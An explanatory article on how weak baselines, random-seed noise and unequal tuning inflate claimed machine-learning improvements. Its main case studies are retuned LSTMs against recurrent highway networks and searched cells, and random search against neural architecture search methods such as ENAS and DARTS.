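# What strong baselines and random search show about improvements in machine learning

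## How an improvement is claimed, and how it can be tested

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. Such a program, called a model, contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training changes them step by step until the model does the task well on the examples. Researchers publish many new methods, including model structures, training algorithms, and ways to prepare the data. To support a new method, its inventors usually run it on a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, and compare its score with that of an existing method, called the baseline. If the new method scores 92% and the baseline 90%, they claim an improvement of two percentage points.

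The size of the claimed improvement therefore depends on the baseline's 90%. Someone chose the baseline's settings, how many times to run it and which result to report, and with more care the figure might have been 91% or 92%. Since the early 2010s, several groups have repeated published comparisons with better-tuned baselines, or have replaced an elaborate automatic search with random choice. Many of the claimed improvements shrank, and some disappeared.

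### From data to a score

Researchers divide the data for a benchmark into three parts. In *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, for example, Bergstra and Bengio (2012) used 10,000 images of handwritten digits as training data, from which the model learned its parameters, 2,000 as validation data, on which they compared differently configured models, and 50,000 as test data, to estimate how well the chosen model handles new images. Lindauer and Hutter (2019) stress in *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* that the test data should be used only for the final report. If a researcher picks the best of many models by their test scores, the best score overstates how well that model performs, because it is partly due to luck with those particular images.

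The configuration consists of hyperparameters, settings that someone chooses before training starts. The learning rate, for example, fixes how far each training step moves the parameters, and a model that learns well at 0.001 may learn nothing at 1. Choosing these settings is slow, because the only sure way to judge a choice is to train a whole model with it. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a standard image-recognition network that takes more than two hours to train on a small benchmark, using a rented cloud machine. Trying sixty choices on that machine would take more than five days, so people limit their searches.

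Chance affects a program's score through the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. The seed typically determines the parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples, so the same program might score 90.3% with seed 1 and 89.8% with seed 2. This run-to-run noise limits the resolution of an evaluation, which is the smallest true improvement it can reliably detect.

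Work on language models, which predict text, often uses two measures. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts, so lower is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words. Formally, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each word that actually follows. The compute-equivalent gain measures how much less computation a new method needs to match the baseline. If the baseline needs 10²¹ arithmetic operations to reach some perplexity and the new method needs half as many, the gain is a factor of 2. An improvement is scale-dependent if this factor changes with the amount of computation.

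### Gains without a better method

The most common way to produce a spurious gain is to tune the new method and neglect the old one. Franceschi and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Yogatama and colleagues on classifying product reviews as positive or negative. The old method was logistic regression, a very simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or short phrase in the review. It reached 91.56% accuracy after an automatic procedure chose its hyperparameters, such as the length of the phrases, whether to drop very common words, and how strongly to penalise large weights. Two convolutional neural networks, the state of the art at the time, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. The reported lead depends on the baseline. The better network was 0.66 points ahead of tuned logistic regression but 3.6 points ahead of another simple classifier in the same table, which looked only at single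 words and scored 88.62%.

Researchers can make an unfair comparison without acting in bad faith. The inventors of a method spend months adjusting it, then copy the baseline's score from an earlier paper or run the baseline with default settings. According to *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (2022), weak baselines can also spread when researchers reuse an earlier experimental design without questioning it. The remedy is equal tuning, which means giving every method in the comparison the same effort and budget. The old method's improvement from equal tuning alone, called its tuning gain, can be large enough to be mistaken for a scientific advance. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2011) attributed several then-recent records in image classification to better configurations of existing techniques.

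Noise can also produce an apparent improvement. A researcher who runs a method ten times and reports the best run will usually beat a baseline that ran once, even if the two methods are identical. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) tested small language models on competition mathematics. One of its benchmarks, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so a single extra solution adds 3.3 points. The models choose their words partly at random, and changing only the random seed for those choices moved scores on the small benchmarks by 5 to 15 points.

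The starting point for many of these models was a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which other groups had trained further by reinforcement learning, that is, by rewarding correct answers. In the re-test the unmodified model averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. For a bell-shaped distribution the best of ten draws lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, here at roughly 36%. DeepScaleR, the only one of the further-trained versions whose gains Hochlehnert and colleagues judged significant across benchmarks, averaged 37.0%. Reporting the best of ten runs would thus have given the unmodified model nearly the whole of a genuine improvement, for free. Three versions from another project, Open-RS, had come with reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, and averaged between 28.9% and 31.3%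 on AIME'24 in the re-test, which is statistically no better than the original. (It is not proof of no gain either: with this much noise, ten seeds cannot separate a true gain of two or three points from none.)

The deliberate version of this is called *seed hacking*. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) simulates it using 500 runs of a single method. The simulation draws ten runs, labels the best three the "proposed method", draws three more at random as the "baseline", and applies statistical tests. It repeats this procedure 1,000 times. Any improvement it finds is false, because both groups come from the same method. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best three of ten runs lie on average about one standard deviation above the mean.

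The seed of the final run accounts for only part of the noise. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) took five tasks, varied one source of chance at a time and trained 200 models for each. Redrawing the training data from the same pool changed the scores most. The starting values of the parameters generally contributed less than half as much variance. Repeating the hyperparameter search with everything else fixed contributed on average about as much as the starting values, and few papers repeat it. The total variation was of the same order as the individual steps by which published records on these tasks had advanced. Some of those steps were still large enough to be statistically significant, and many small steps can add up to far more than the noise. The finding therefore casts much more doubt on single comparisons than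 on a field's progress over a decade.

Conventional error bars often leave out most of the variation in a benchmark score. They estimate how much the score would change if the benchmark had different questions. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of training recipes for a language model, that error was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs with identical data and settings was roughly twice as large.

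Finally, a new method may score better because its model has more parameters or trained for longer, both of which usually improve results. Lindauer and Hutter give an example from neural architecture search (NAS), the automated search for a neural network's structure. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, a package of changes to the training procedure improved test accuracy by 3%, whereas choosing the best structure in a popular search space improved it by less than 1%. The package included wider networks, more passes through the data, and several techniques for altering the images and preventing memorisation. A paper that uses both the package and a new structure, and compares the result with an older paper's plain training, can easily attribute the whole difference to the structure.

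With language models, the extra computation may come after training. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that a tighter limit on the length of a model's answers lowered its score, so a comparison of two models under different limits partly measures the effect of the limits. A fair test holds parameters and computation equal, or reports the compute-equivalent gain. A method that can use additional computation when the baseline cannot is still an advance, but showing this requires an experiment that gives the baseline the same budget.

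### Random search

Equal tuning requires a procedure that is easy to set up and doesn't depend on the researcher's skill at guessing good settings. Random search is one of the simplest. The researcher first fixes a search space, which is the set of designs or settings that can be tried. For example, it might include every learning rate between 0.00001 and 0.1 combined with every dropout rate between 0 and 0.5 (the dropout rate is the share of the network's units switched off at random at each training step). The researcher then draws many combinations at random, without using earlier results to choose later ones, trains a model with each, and keeps the one that does best on the validation data.

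It sounds hopeless, and a short calculation explains why it isn't. Let a fraction *p* of the search space be good, so that one random draw lands on a good point with probability *p* and misses with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are independent, so all *n* of them miss with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 5% of the search space is good (*p* = 5%) and the search makes 60 random draws (*n* = 60), the chance that every draw misses is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the search has about a 95% chance of success. If only 1% of the space is good, a 95% chance of success takes 299 draws. Franceschi and colleagues trace this argument to work by Brooks in 1958.

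The formula does not include the number of hyperparameters, so if "good" means only "among the best 5% of this space", sixty draws are enough for any space. But the best 5% of a badly chosen space may contain nothing useful, and if the good region is very narrow, a point in the best 5% may still be much worse than the optimum. Noisy validation scores also make it harder for the researcher to recognise a good point after drawing it. Finally, *p* can shrink quickly as the number of important hyperparameters grows. Franceschi and colleagues take a case in which each important hyperparameter must fall in the right half of its range. With three of them, *p* is one eighth, and 23 draws give 95% confidence; with ten, by the same formula, it takes more than 3,000.

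Random search works when few hyperparameters matter, and in that case it also beats the traditional method, grid search, in which the researcher lists a few values for each hyperparameter and tries every combination. With nine trials and two hyperparameters, of which only the learning rate makes a difference, a three-by-three grid tests three learning rates three times each, while random search tests nine. The disparity grows with the number of hyperparameters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works out the case of 60 trials and six hyperparameters, where a grid can test about two values of each and random search tests 60. If the good learning rates fill 5% of the range, in an unknown location, two grid values have roughly a 10% chance of hitting them, while 60 random values have the 95% chance calculated above.

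Bergstra and Bengio tested whether a researcher could know in advance which hyperparameters matter and build a good grid for those alone. They tuned a simple neural network with seven hyperparameters on eight image-classification tasks and estimated from the scores how sensitive the results were to each hyperparameter. Between one and four hyperparameters dominated on any one task. The learning rate was always among them, but the others varied, so a grid that suited one task would have wasted most of its trials on another.

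Bergstra and Bengio compared random search with the grid searches that Larochelle and colleagues had published in 2007, which tried about 100 grid points per task on average. Random search did as well or better with eight trials. When Bergstra and Bengio added image preprocessing options to the search space, many of them harmful, random search needed 32 trials to beat the old grids consistently. With 64 or more trials, it found better models than had been found in the smaller space.

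Random search did less well on a harder case in the same paper, tuning deep belief networks, an early kind of deep network with up to 32 hyperparameters. Larochelle and colleagues had tuned them with a mixture of grids and expert judgement, using an average of 41 trials per task. Bergstra and Bengio gave random search 128 trials per task. It found a better model on one task, an equally good one on four and a worse one on three. Unlike random search, the experts could learn from each result before choosing the next trial, and in a space where good regions are small, this helped more than running about three times as many trials.

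Random search is a useful baseline because it learns nothing from its results. Any search method said to learn from its results ought to beat it, given the same search space and the same number of trials. Bergstra and Bengio proposed random search as a baseline for such methods, and *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) still calls it a critical baseline for new tuning methods.

Random sampling is easily confused with random search but is cruder. Lindauer and Hutter define it as drawing a single design from the space and returning it without any evaluation. Its expected score is the average over the whole space, so it measures how good the space is before any search. This matters most in NAS, where, as White, Safari and colleagues (2022) describe in *Neural Architecture Search*, a space may hold anything from a few thousand structures to more than 10²⁰, and designers usually model it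 on networks already known to work well. For example, if the designs in a space score 93% on average, with a standard deviation of half a point, random sampling has an expected score of 93%. Random search with 60 noiseless trials reaches about 94.2% if the scores follow a bell curve. If a sophisticated search then reaches 94.3% and an older network scores 91%, about 2 points of the lead come from the design of the space, 1.2 from trying many candidates, and 0.1 from the more sophisticated method.

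If many published gains come from tuning, luck or extra resources, large real improvements may be rare, and researchers may mostly have been measuring noise between them. Alternatively, large improvements may exist that researchers are missing. Noise alone would not explain this well, since it hides small gains far better than large ones. A large gain would more likely go unnoticed because it appears only at a scale few can afford to test, or because nobody has tried the idea. The answer matters to the dispute over whether AI progress will be gradual or sudden. If large improvements are rare, progress has to come mainly from more computation and many small steps, but if many remain undiscovered, whoever finds several in quick succession could move ahead abruptly.

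## Retuned LSTMs against newer recurrent networks

Recurrent neural networks, a standard tool for predicting text in the mid-2010s, provide an unusually well-documented case of a neglected baseline. A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a state, which is a list of numbers that carries information forward. At each word, it updates this state and uses it to compute a probability for every possible next word. The simplest version is hard to train on long texts because the signal that corrects the parameters shrinks or grows exponentially as it travels back through many steps.

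The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a memory with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each word and uses to scale another number. If $c_t$ is one number in the memory after word *t*, then

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,j_t.$$

Here $j_t$ is new content, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. An output gate sets how much of the memory the rest of the network receives. When $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, the memory stays almost unchanged, so the network can carry information, such as whether the subject was plural, across a long clause.

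By 2016 two newer designs had better published scores than the LSTM. In *Recurrent Highway Networks*, Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) replaced the LSTM's single update per word with several in a row. Each layer of their recurrent highway network (RHN) uses a gate to set the proportions in which it mixes a new value with the value it received. They note that an RHN with only one layer is essentially a basic LSTM variant. They tested the RHN on the Penn Treebank, a small collection of Wall Street Journal text on which many groups compared language models. With the number of parameters fixed, test perplexity fell from 90.6 with one layer to 65.4 with ten. The LSTM they named as the directly comparable baseline had scored 73.2 in another group's paper.

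In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) used a controller network to design the cell, the part of a recurrent network that updates its state. The controller built cells from additions, multiplications and four simple functions. Zoph and Le trained a language model with each proposed cell and rewarded the controller for low validation perplexity. The controller tried 15,000 of about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible cells, with all other hyperparameters fixed. They then ran a grid search for the best cell over the learning rate, the dropout rates, the starting values and the point at which the learning rate begins to fall. The tuned model reached a perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million parameters and 62.4 with 54 million.

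Zoph and Le compared these figures with LSTM scores from other papers. In *Revisiting Activation Regularization for Language RNNs*, Merity, McCann and Socher (2017) pointed out that no LSTM had gone through the same hyperparameter search, so much of the lead might be due to tuning. They also trained an ordinary two-layer LSTM with simple penalties on large outputs and on abrupt changes in output between words. It scored 65.4, the same as the RHN, but had about twice as many parameters.

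### Equal tuning on the Penn Treebank

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned all three designs in one code base. They chose hyperparameters with Google Vizier, a black-box tuner, meaning it receives only the settings tried and their scores. Vizier fits a statistical model to these scores and next tries the settings where the model predicts the most improvement.

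The tuner adjusted six settings: the learning rate, the share of parameters used to represent the input words, three dropout rates (for the inputs, the state and the outputs), and the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. LSTMs with several layers had a seventh, the dropout rate between layers. Tuning one four-layer LSTM took about 1,500 trials. Every network had a fixed total of either 10 or 24 million parameters, so larger word representations left fewer for the recurrent part.

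To see how hard the good settings were to find, Melis and colleagues restricted each setting of that LSTM to an interval around its best value, covering 15 to 25% of its range. The vast majority of combinations in this region came within 3 points of the best perplexity, and results worsened quickly outside it. A grid with five values for each of six settings, enough to place one point in such a region, takes 5⁶ = 15,625 trials. (The paper prints 6⁵, nearly 8,000, which swaps the base and exponent.) Random search would do no better here. If the good values fill a fifth of each range and all six settings matter, one draw in 15,625 succeeds, and a 95% chance of success takes about 47,000 draws, which few groups could have run.

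The test perplexities on the Penn Treebank were as follows, with the size of each published network in brackets.

| Network | Published | Retuned, 10 million parameters | Retuned, 24 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million) | 59.6 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 (24 million) | 63.5 | 62.2 |
| Searched cell | 64.0 (25 million); 62.4 (54 million) | 62.7 | 59.7 |

The published LSTM result comes from Inan and colleagues (2016). The LSTM ranked last before retuning and first afterwards. At roughly equal model size, retuning lowered the LSTM's perplexity by 10.7 points, the searched cell's by 4.3 and the RHN's by 3.2. Melis and colleagues think the RHN gained least because its inventors had already tuned it well, which they call nearly unavoidable while developing a model. The searched cell had also been tuned already, by grid search.

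They also measured how large a difference in perplexity has to be to be meaningful. Retraining the models at their best settings with other random seeds changed perplexity by roughly 0.4 on the Penn Treebank. Nearly as much variation remained with the same seed, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order and the rounding errors differ. The gap between validation and test scores was very stable. Allowing for this variation, they call a difference of 1.0 statistically robust.

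By that standard, the LSTM's leads of 3.9 over the RHN at 24 million parameters and 3.1 over the searched cell at 10 million are reliable. Its lead of 1.4 over the searched cell at 24 million is only just above the threshold, and I would not rely on it because the LSTM's score is the best of three depths (one, two and four layers), while the searched cell was tried with only one layer. With one layer, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the searched cell 59.7, which is a tie.

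The RHN's published lead over the LSTM was 3.6 points, far more than run-to-run noise would produce, so the RHN did predict better than the LSTM as people then configured it. The mistake was attributing that lead to the RHN's structure.

### Two other datasets

Wikitext-2 consists of lightly edited Wikipedia articles. It has about twice as much text as the Penn Treebank and three times the vocabulary. At 24 million parameters, the retuned LSTM scored 65.9, the searched cell 69.8 and the RHN 75.6. At 10 million, the scores were 69.1, 75.9 and 79.5. The controller had selected the searched cell by its validation scores on the Penn Treebank, and Melis and colleagues suspect that the cell's structure overfitted to that dataset, though they would want results for deeper versions before concluding this.

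Earlier groups had usually run models on Wikitext-2 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank. When Melis and colleagues did this with their one-layer LSTM at 24 million parameters, it scored 76.3, compared with 65.9 when they tuned the settings on Wikitext-2. A researcher who borrowed settings for the LSTM and tuned only the searched cell would have reported that the cell was 6.5 points better than the LSTM, although it was 3.9 points worse when both were tuned on Wikitext-2.

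The Enwik8 task is to predict the next character in the first 100 million characters of a Wikipedia dump. The usual measure is bits per character, the base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, and lower is again better. With 46 million parameters, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.30 and the searched cell scored 1.33. With 27 million, the LSTM and the RHN both scored 1.31 and the searched cell scored 1.40. Melis and colleagues describe all three designs as closely matched, but that description fits the LSTM and the RHN much better than the searched cell.

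None of these networks equalled the 1.27 that Zilly and colleagues had published for an RHN with 46 million parameters, but the retuned models had trained for only about a tenth as long. Merity, Keskar and Socher (2018), in *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales*, later reached 1.232 with an LSTM of 47 million parameters. However, they took the RHN's 1.27 from the original paper, so they were comparing their LSTM with an RHN that nobody had retuned.

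### How much of the gain was tuning

Melis and colleagues changed the network as well as retuning it, so tuning alone does not account for the LSTM's fall from 69.0 to 58.3. Shared embeddings and variational dropout cannot explain the difference, since the published LSTM already had both. With shared embeddings, the network uses the same list of numbers for a word when reading it and when predicting it. Without them, the best retuned LSTM's score rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Variational dropout switches off the same units throughout a sequence, while ordinary dropout picks new ones at each word. Without variational dropout, the score rose to 64.5.

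Down-projection compresses the network's output before the final prediction, which frees parameters for the recurrent part. It improved some of the shallow networks by about 2 to 5 points on the Penn Treebank and by about 10 to 18 on Wikitext-2. But tuning almost always left it out of the four-layer LSTM, so it cannot explain the 58.3. Skip connections, which pass each layer's output directly to the end of the network, may have helped the deeper LSTMs, but Melis and colleagues did not test them separately.

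A small change to the gates mattered more. The retuned LSTMs cap the input gate at $1-f_t$, which keeps every number in the memory between −1 and 1. With ordinary gates, the four-layer network scored 61.3, worse than the cell found by search. A one-layer LSTM with ordinary gates and 10 million parameters scored 58.9, slightly better than its capped version. The LSTM could therefore match its rivals without the cap, although the record of 58.3 depended on the cap.

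The Wikitext-2 results measure the effect of tuning more cleanly, because the code, data and type of network stayed the same. The one-layer LSTM improved by 10.4 points at 24 million parameters, and by 14.1 at 10 million, when its settings were tuned on Wikitext-2 instead of the Penn Treebank. Tuning alone can produce gains as large as the whole improvement on the Penn Treebank, at least when the original settings were borrowed from another dataset.

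### A gain that nobody had claimed

After retuning, the newer designs no longer had the advantage claimed for them, and the LSTM, a twenty-year-old design, had improved by 10.7 points. That gain is about three times the RHN's published lead over the LSTM and twice that of the searched cell at similar size. Researchers had missed it while looking for better structures. This case counts against treating failed replications as evidence that large improvements are rare, because a large gain did exist even though the structural gains were spurious.

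Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017) independently found the same result in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*. Their three-layer LSTM reached a perplexity of 57.3 on the Penn Treebank with 24 million parameters, and 65.8 on Wikitext-2 with 33 million. They kept the LSTM's equations unchanged and chose the settings by trial and error, without an automatic tuner. Their network, the AWD-LSTM, relied on changes to training. The most important was weight-dropping, which disables a random selection of the connections from one state to the next and keeps the same ones disabled throughout a sequence. The training algorithm also returned an average of the parameters over many late steps, instead of the parameters from the last step.

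Merity and colleagues then removed the ingredients one at a time. Without weight-dropping, perplexity on the Penn Treebank rose from 57.3 to 68.9, nearly identical to the published LSTM's. Without the averaging it rose to 63.7, and without embedding dropout, which hides whole words during training, to 62.7. These figures may overstate what each ingredient contributes, because the remaining settings suited the full recipe. They still suggest that part of the LSTM's gain came from new training techniques rather than from retuning existing settings. Weight-dropping would also work on other recurrent networks, as the paper notes, but the RHN and the searched cell were trained without it.

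An earlier experiment had already cast doubt on the search for better cells. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) compared the standard LSTM with eight variants that each changed one thing, such as removing the forget gate or tying it to the input gate. The tasks were to label speech sounds, to read handwriting from pen movements, and to predict the next notes in Bach chorales. The researchers ran a random search of 200 trials for each of the nine designs on each task, which came to 5,400 runs and about 15 years of processor time.

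In the best 20 trials of each search, no variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM on any task. Removing the forget gate, or the function that limits the size of the output, made results significantly worse on all three tasks. The learning rate explained more than two thirds of the variation in test scores on every task, so someone who compared two variants at a learning rate that happened to suit one of them could easily have mistaken the effect of the learning rate for an effect of the structure. The test could have missed small gains. Because the variants were modest changes, the result also does not rule out that a quite different cell would be better.

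Even researchers who knew about the problem did not always avoid it. Greff and colleagues submitted their study in 2015, and three of the five, Srivastava, Koutník and Schmidhuber, went on to develop the RHN with Zilly. In one experiment in the RHN paper they tuned fairly, giving the RHN and two other deep recurrent designs 60 random settings each at every depth. But for the main comparison on the Penn Treebank, they took the LSTM's score from elsewhere.

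### Limits of the comparison

Melis and colleagues concede that their setup may somehow favour LSTMs. The depth of the networks is one reason to take this seriously. They ran the RHN with five layers, although Zilly and colleagues had found that perplexity kept improving up to ten. The searched cell had a single layer on both word-level datasets. A ten-layer RHN with 1,500 trials of tuning might have closed some of the 3.9-point gap, but nobody in these studies ran one.

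Models with equal numbers of parameters can also differ in how much computation they need. A ten-layer RHN updates its state ten times per word, and Zoph and Le reported that their cell ran more than twice as fast for that reason. A comparison at equal training compute could have changed the ranking, probably to the RHN's disadvantage.

The datasets are the more serious limit. The Penn Treebank has only about a million words of training text, so a network with 24 million parameters can memorise much of it, and its test score depends heavily on regularisation (dropout, weight decay and other measures against memorising). In 2018, Merity and colleagues trained 200 models with random settings on Wikitext-2, using a faster relative of the LSTM. Three dropout rates affected the results most, and the number and size of the layers mattered relatively little. This does not contradict Greff and colleagues,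 because the initial learning rate was kept fixed. The LSTM and the RHN performed equally well on Enwik8, where regularisation matters least.

These results suggest that several recurrent cells have similar capacity and that the apparent differences between them came mostly from training and regularisation. They are weak evidence about other architectures trained on far more text, where the Transformer did outperform the LSTM.

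## Random search against neural architecture search

Retuning removed the searched recurrent cell's lead over the LSTM, but it did not test the search that had produced the cell. Testing the search requires finding out how good a cell random search would find in the same search space. This mattered because these searches took a lot of computation. According to White and colleagues, Zoph and Le used 800 graphics processors for two weeks.

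*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) divides a NAS method into a search space, a search method that picks which designs to try, and an evaluation method that estimates how good each design is. Improving any of these raises the final score, so a record score alone does not show that the search method helped.

### A cell-based search space

The best hand-designed image-recognition networks often repeat one pattern many times. In 2018 Zoph and colleagues therefore proposed searching only for a small block, called a cell, and stacking copies of it to form the network. White and colleagues call this perhaps the most popular type of search space. Researchers set the rest by hand, including the number of cells and how they connect.

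Many comparisons use the search spaces of DARTS (differentiable architecture search), a method that Liu, Simonyan and Yang published in 2019. Its space for language models contains recurrent cells with eight nodes, each of which performs one step of the computation. A node receives either the cell's input or the output of one earlier node, so the first node has one possible source, the second has two, and the eighth has eight. The node then applies one of four functions. Tanh squeezes a number into the range from −1 to 1, the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the identity changes nothing. The number of possible cells is

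$$8!\times 4^8\approx 2.6\times 10^9.$$

The DARTS search space for images contains about 10¹⁸ designs. Each design consists of two cells, a normal one and one that halves the image's resolution. A cell has four nodes, and each node takes two earlier outputs and applies an operation to each, such as a convolution, which slides a small filter across the image, or pooling, which merges neighbouring values. The final network always has 20 cells and the same initial width, so even a random design has an overall structure that people chose.

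Fully training a design to evaluate it took four hours of processor time on CIFAR-10 and half a day on the Penn Treebank. Weight sharing, which ENAS (efficient neural architecture search) introduced in 2018, takes far less computation. All designs share one pool of parameters, so two networks with the same convolution in the same position use the same numbers for it. After training the pool once, a researcher can score a new design without training it. ENAS combines weight sharing with a controller like Zoph and Le's. DARTS also shares parameters, but it blends all the operations at each position, adjusts the proportions of the blend during training, and then keeps the operation with the largest proportion.

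### Random search with the same budget

The ENAS and DARTS papers had compared their methods with random search, but gave it very little computation. The ENAS paper evaluated a single random architecture, and the DARTS paper evaluated eight on the Penn Treebank and 24 on CIFAR-10. Li and Talwalkar gave random search roughly as much computation as DARTS.

The first baseline combined random search with early stopping, which stops training designs that start badly. It trains each random architecture for one pass through the data, then trains the best quarter until they reach four passes, and repeats this selection, quadrupling the number of passes each time, up to a limit of 300. If it starts with 256 architectures, 64 go on to four passes, 16 to 16 passes, four to 64 and one to 256. That takes 1,024 passes, compared with 65,536 for training all 256 architectures for 256 passes. The procedure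 can discard a good design that learns slowly. It tried more than 300 architectures on the Penn Treebank in two days of processor time, and more than 700 on CIFAR-10 in nine.

Li and Talwalkar then combined random search with weight sharing. On the Penn Treebank, they drew a new random cell for each small batch of training text and updated only the shared parameters that cell used. After this training, they drew 2,000 random cells, scored each on held-out text with the shared parameters, and trained the best one from scratch for 300 passes. They ran this procedure four times and trained the best of the four resulting cells in full, for 3,600 passes. The method differs from ENAS and DARTS only in that it doesn't learn which designs are promising.

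The table shows the test results. The CIFAR-10 averages are over ten seeds for the final training.

| Method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error, average | CIFAR-10 error, best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search as run for the DARTS paper | 59.4 | 3.29% | – |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% | 2.85% |
| Random search with weight sharing | 55.5 | 2.85% | 2.71% |
| ENAS, published | 56.3 | – | 2.89% |
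| DARTS, published | 55.7 | 2.76% | – |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% | 2.62% |

Random search with early stopping matched ENAS on the Penn Treebank, with a perplexity of 56.4 against 56.3. Li and Talwalkar could not reproduce ENAS's 56.3 with the published cell and code, and the same cell scored 58.6 when Liu and colleagues trained it with the DARTS code. On CIFAR-10, random search had a test error of 2.85% against 2.89% for ENAS, but 2.85% was the best of ten seeds. The average was 3.03% with a standard deviation of 0.13, so chance alone would put the best of ten seeds at about 2.83%. ENAS's result was reported without an average, so it is unclear how much of it was due to chance.

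DARTS beat early stopping on both benchmarks. Its lead of 0.5 to 0.7 perplexity on the Penn Treebank is too small to mean much, because a second run of random search with weight sharing scored 56.5, one point worse than the first. Its lead of about 0.25 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is more reliable. Part of that lead may come from network size, since the DARTS network had 3.3 million parameters and the early-stopping network had 2.2 million. But DARTS also beat all six runs of random search with weight sharing, whose average test errors ranged from 2.85% to 3.00%. The network from the first of those runs was larger than the DARTS network, at 4.3 million parameters.

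Random search with weight sharing also received some tuning. With DARTS's settings for training the pool, the architectures it chose on CIFAR-10 averaged 3.45% error over four trials, against 2.94% for DARTS. Li and Talwalkar reduced the error of random search to 3.03% by training the pool for longer, widening the network and scoring more architectures. They also ranked the architectures on test images, so the CIFAR-10 results are somewhat too favorable. They left early stopping at its default settings.

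An older design, the LSTM with weight-dropping, matched the published ENAS result on the Penn Treebank without any search for a new cell. Merity and colleagues had tuned its hyperparameters by hand and reached a perplexity of 57.3. It reached 56.3 when the same early-stopping procedure chose them instead.

Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers presenting new NAS methods at three leading conferences since 2018. They checked each for the search code, the final training code, a record of hyperparameter tuning, and the random seeds. None of the 12 was exactly reproducible. Six came with search code, but none of those six gave the seeds. A paper can fail this strict standard and still be right. DARTS failed it, but the reruns came very close to its published results.

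### How good an average architecture is

Random sampling is an even weaker baseline than random search because it returns one design without testing it. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, ran several search methods ten times each with different seeds, drew ten random architectures, and trained all the resulting architectures in the same way. On the Penn Treebank, the random cells averaged a validation perplexity of 60.1, compared with 59.9 for ENAS, 60.6 for DARTS, and 62.0 for NAO, a method that learns to predict scores. The best cell in these runs was randomly drawn and had a perplexity of 57.6.

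On CIFAR-10, the random architectures averaged about 96.5% accuracy, DARTS 96.6%, ENAS 96.8% and NAO 96.9%. Yu and colleagues conclude that none of the methods significantly outperforms random sampling, but in their own statistical tests on the image data, ENAS and NAO did, by less than half a percentage point.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight methods on five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they ran eight searches and drew eight random architectures from the method's search space, then trained both groups with the method's training recipe. The searched architectures had higher average accuracy than the random ones in 27 of the 40 comparisons and lower in 13. The relative improvement in accuracy ranged from −3.4% to +2.9% and averaged about 0.14%.

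Seven of the eight methods beat the random baseline on CIFAR-10, by at most 0.74%, and results on the other datasets were more erratic. Yang and colleagues used the hyperparameters that the methods' inventors had tuned on CIFAR-10 for every dataset, so some of the failures may come from poorly suited settings, as with the LSTM on Wikitext-2. Even so, a method that needs retuning for every dataset is less useful than its inventors claimed, especially as they rarely counted the resources that tuning requires.

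The 3% gain from the training recipe that Lindauer and Hutter cite comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried ten recipes on the same eight random architectures from the DARTS image space. The gain is the difference between the plainest and richest recipes. The largest gain from search on CIFAR-10 was 0.69 points. With the richest recipe, the best of the eight random architectures reached 98.15%, only 0.25 points below the best published result at the time.

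To test whether the operations in the cell explained the good scores, they also replaced most of these operations with deliberately poor choices, such as plain convolutions with very large filters, and trained 56 random architectures from the new space. Average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. Changing the number of cells, which people choose by hand, had a much larger effect. Most of the quality of a network from this space therefore comes from the skeleton that every design shares.

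### The spread of architectures and run-to-run noise

Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the DARTS image space to measure how much their accuracy varies. Accuracy averaged 97.03%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and ranged from 96.18% to 97.56%. The published accuracy of DARTS, 97.24%, is about one standard deviation above the average.

Part of this narrow spread is noise. When Yang and colleagues trained 32 architectures twice, changing only the seed, the two accuracies differed by 0.13 points on average. If the noise follows a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 0.12 points for a single run, and noise makes up roughly a quarter of the variance among the 214 scores. The best architecture scored 0.53 points above the mean, and about 0.13 of that was probably luck. Changing the seed also reversed which architecture scored higher in about a quarter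 of all pairs.

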